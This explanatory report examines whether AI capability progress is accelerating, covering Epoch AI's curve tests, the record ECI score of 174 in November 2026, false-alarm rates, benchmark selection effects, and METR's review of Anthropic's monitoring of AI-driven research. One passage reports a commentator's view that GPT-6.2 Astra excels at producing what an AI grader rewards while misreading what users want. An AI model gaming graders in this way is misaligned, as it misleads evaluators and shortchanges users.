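Epoch AI's first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one, so it couldn't rule out that progress had been speeding up smoothly all along. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves included a straight line, two separate lines, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch AI tested how well each curve forecast later models. It fitted the curve to the earliest models, predicted all the later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by the size of their prediction errors over the following six months. Then it removed individual data points to see whether the top-ranked curve changed.

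| Measure | Best description | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Two lines | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Two lines | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Two lines | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | One straight line | No sign of it |

Across the first three measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the test can't determine the growth rate. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose which curves to test. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them.

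WeirdML V2 is a useful exception. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. Alternatively, the test may have missed an acceleration, because the data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may be smaller in work that a computer can't check, such as negotiating or giving advice. The measures also overlap. FrontierMath and the mock mathematics competition, for example, contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index. The three positive results out of four are therefore weaker evidence of a speed-up than three independent results would be.

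### The record of 174

Epoch AI's two-line analysis used data from September 1, 2026. The last record-setting model in it was Claude Fable 5, released in June with an ECI of 162.5. The trend line predicted 162.0 for the release date, so Fable 5 was almost exactly on it. Epoch AI extended the line to January 2027 and added a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*), and it set the record of 174. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026) and tied that record.

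| Date | Trend line | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2026 | 167.7 | 164.2 to 173.7 |
| November 12, 2026 | 168.0 | 164.5 to 174.1 |
| November 19, 2026 | 168.3 | 164.7 to 174.4 |

A value of 174 is about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it, and close to the upper edge of the band. If the old trend had continued, a new record would be that high only about one time in twenty. This is a reason to suspect a second acceleration, but not yet good evidence of one. Fable 5's value had an interval more than 6 points wide. If the interval around 174 is similar, the true value could be anywhere from about 171, well inside the band, to 177, far outside it.

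Epoch AI also changed its method between the two dates. The trend line comes from the older least-squares fit, and the values of 174 come from the newer Bayesian fit, which treats scores near 0 and 1 differently. Those scores matter most for the strongest models. A fair comparison would require recalculating the whole series with the new method and refitting the trend.

The tie does show that the high value isn't peculiar to one developer. But users have been less impressed by GPT-6.2 Astra than its score suggests. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes mostly negative feedback. He finds that the model can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. If he is right, some of its benchmark gains may not carry over to ordinary work.

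### How often does the method give a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily and then suddenly rose faster, along with benchmarks that became harder at a constant rate. They then generated scores, fitted the index to them, and looked for a point where the leading models' estimated capability began to rise faster.

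With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the method detected an eightfold speed-up hardly sooner than a doubling.

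The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. The two findings are related, because a method that can flag an acceleration after a few months of data will often react to a few models that scored well by chance.

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose that chance was 20% and the method detects every real acceleration. In 100 such situations, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones (38% of the other 80), so about 40% of alarms would be correct. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, only about 64% would be correct.

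Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations to investigate. The 2024 acceleration has more support than a newly flagged one would, because almost two years of faster progress followed it in the data to 2025. The high values of November 2026 are much closer to a newly flagged acceleration.

### Tests written in response to models

The simulated benchmarks became harder on a fixed schedule, but real benchmark creators choose tasks that current models can't do. Index builders select further when they favor benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Several measures of progress could therefore share the same distortion.

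Suppose a benchmark creator writes 200 questions, each of which the best current model answers correctly half the time. The creator tests the model once and keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, so its published score is 0. A new model with the same ability then scores about 50%, which looks like a breakthrough, but the old model would also score about 50% if anyone ran it again. An index that includes the published score will rate the old model too low and exaggerate the gain.

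This kind of selection would make progress look too fast, but it would make progress appear to speed up only if the selection had become stronger. That could have happened around 2024. Ho and colleagues list 17 benchmarks released before the break in April 2024, and most, such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, are too easy to distinguish recent models. ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond are the main exceptions. The fast part of the trend therefore depends mostly on benchmarks released after it began.

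One check is to estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks older than the model, so that nobody can have written or chosen a test in response to it. None of Epoch AI's three trend analyses reports this check. It would be hard to do for the whole series because few old benchmarks remain useful, but it could work for a new model such as Fable 5.2, which came out after many recent benchmarks.

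The check would also leave one distortion in place or even worsen it, because developers have had more time to train for an old benchmark and its questions are more likely to have leaked. An index builder therefore also needs the opposite comparison, which tests old and new models on a new benchmark that no developer has seen and that was written without consulting any model.

Problems from competitions for people come close to being unfiltered, because they are written to challenge students, not selected because AI models fail them. Epoch AI's mathematics index draws on such problems and still shows an acceleration, which is good evidence that filtered questions are not the whole explanation. But this result doesn't resolve the concern about checkable domains, because mathematics is among the subjects where developers have trained models hardest.

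### Anthropic's own index

Governments and AI developers care about an acceleration in AI progress mainly because AI itself might cause it. If AI models do more of the research that produces their successors, each generation could arrive faster than the last. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to watch for such an acceleration.

Anthropic's values don't match Epoch AI's because Anthropic uses mostly internal benchmarks, which have few links to the public ones. Epoch AI may also revise its two anchors, which would change all its values again. A slope ratio is easier to compare between indices because it doesn't depend on the size of a point. It can still differ between two sets of benchmarks if one set covers skills in which progress has sped up more.

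The first results were mixed, with a much larger jump for Claude Mythos Preview than for Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough independent check on Anthropic's later progress. Between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of about 14 points a year. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was 23 points a year. If the second period instead ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower than Fable 5, the rate is about 18. Progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up, but the size of the increase depends heavily on a single model.

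Even a clear bend would not show that AI research assistance had caused it. The simplest alternative is a larger training run. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute adds about 9 ECI points. If a point is about the same size on both scales, Mythos Preview's 5.8-point jump would take roughly four times as much compute as the trend implies. Later models should return to the trend if a single large training run caused the jump, whereas the slope should keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development. Opus 4.7's small gain fits the training-run explanation better, but Opus 4.7 may simply be a smaller model than Mythos Preview.

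An index can't separate these causes because it contains only scores. Separating them requires evidence from inside the company about what its researchers did and how much AI helped them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on such evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. Most of this evidence wasn't public.

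METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The objection applies to an index too, because a model can stay below Anthropic's threshold for automated research while the index's trend is already steepening.

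METR published its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic on November 5, 2026. A summary by Globaia pairs METR's estimate with a benchmark trend from Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months and said the risk of still faster acceleration was significant, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. The estimate is subjective and covers one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that the index doesn't cover.
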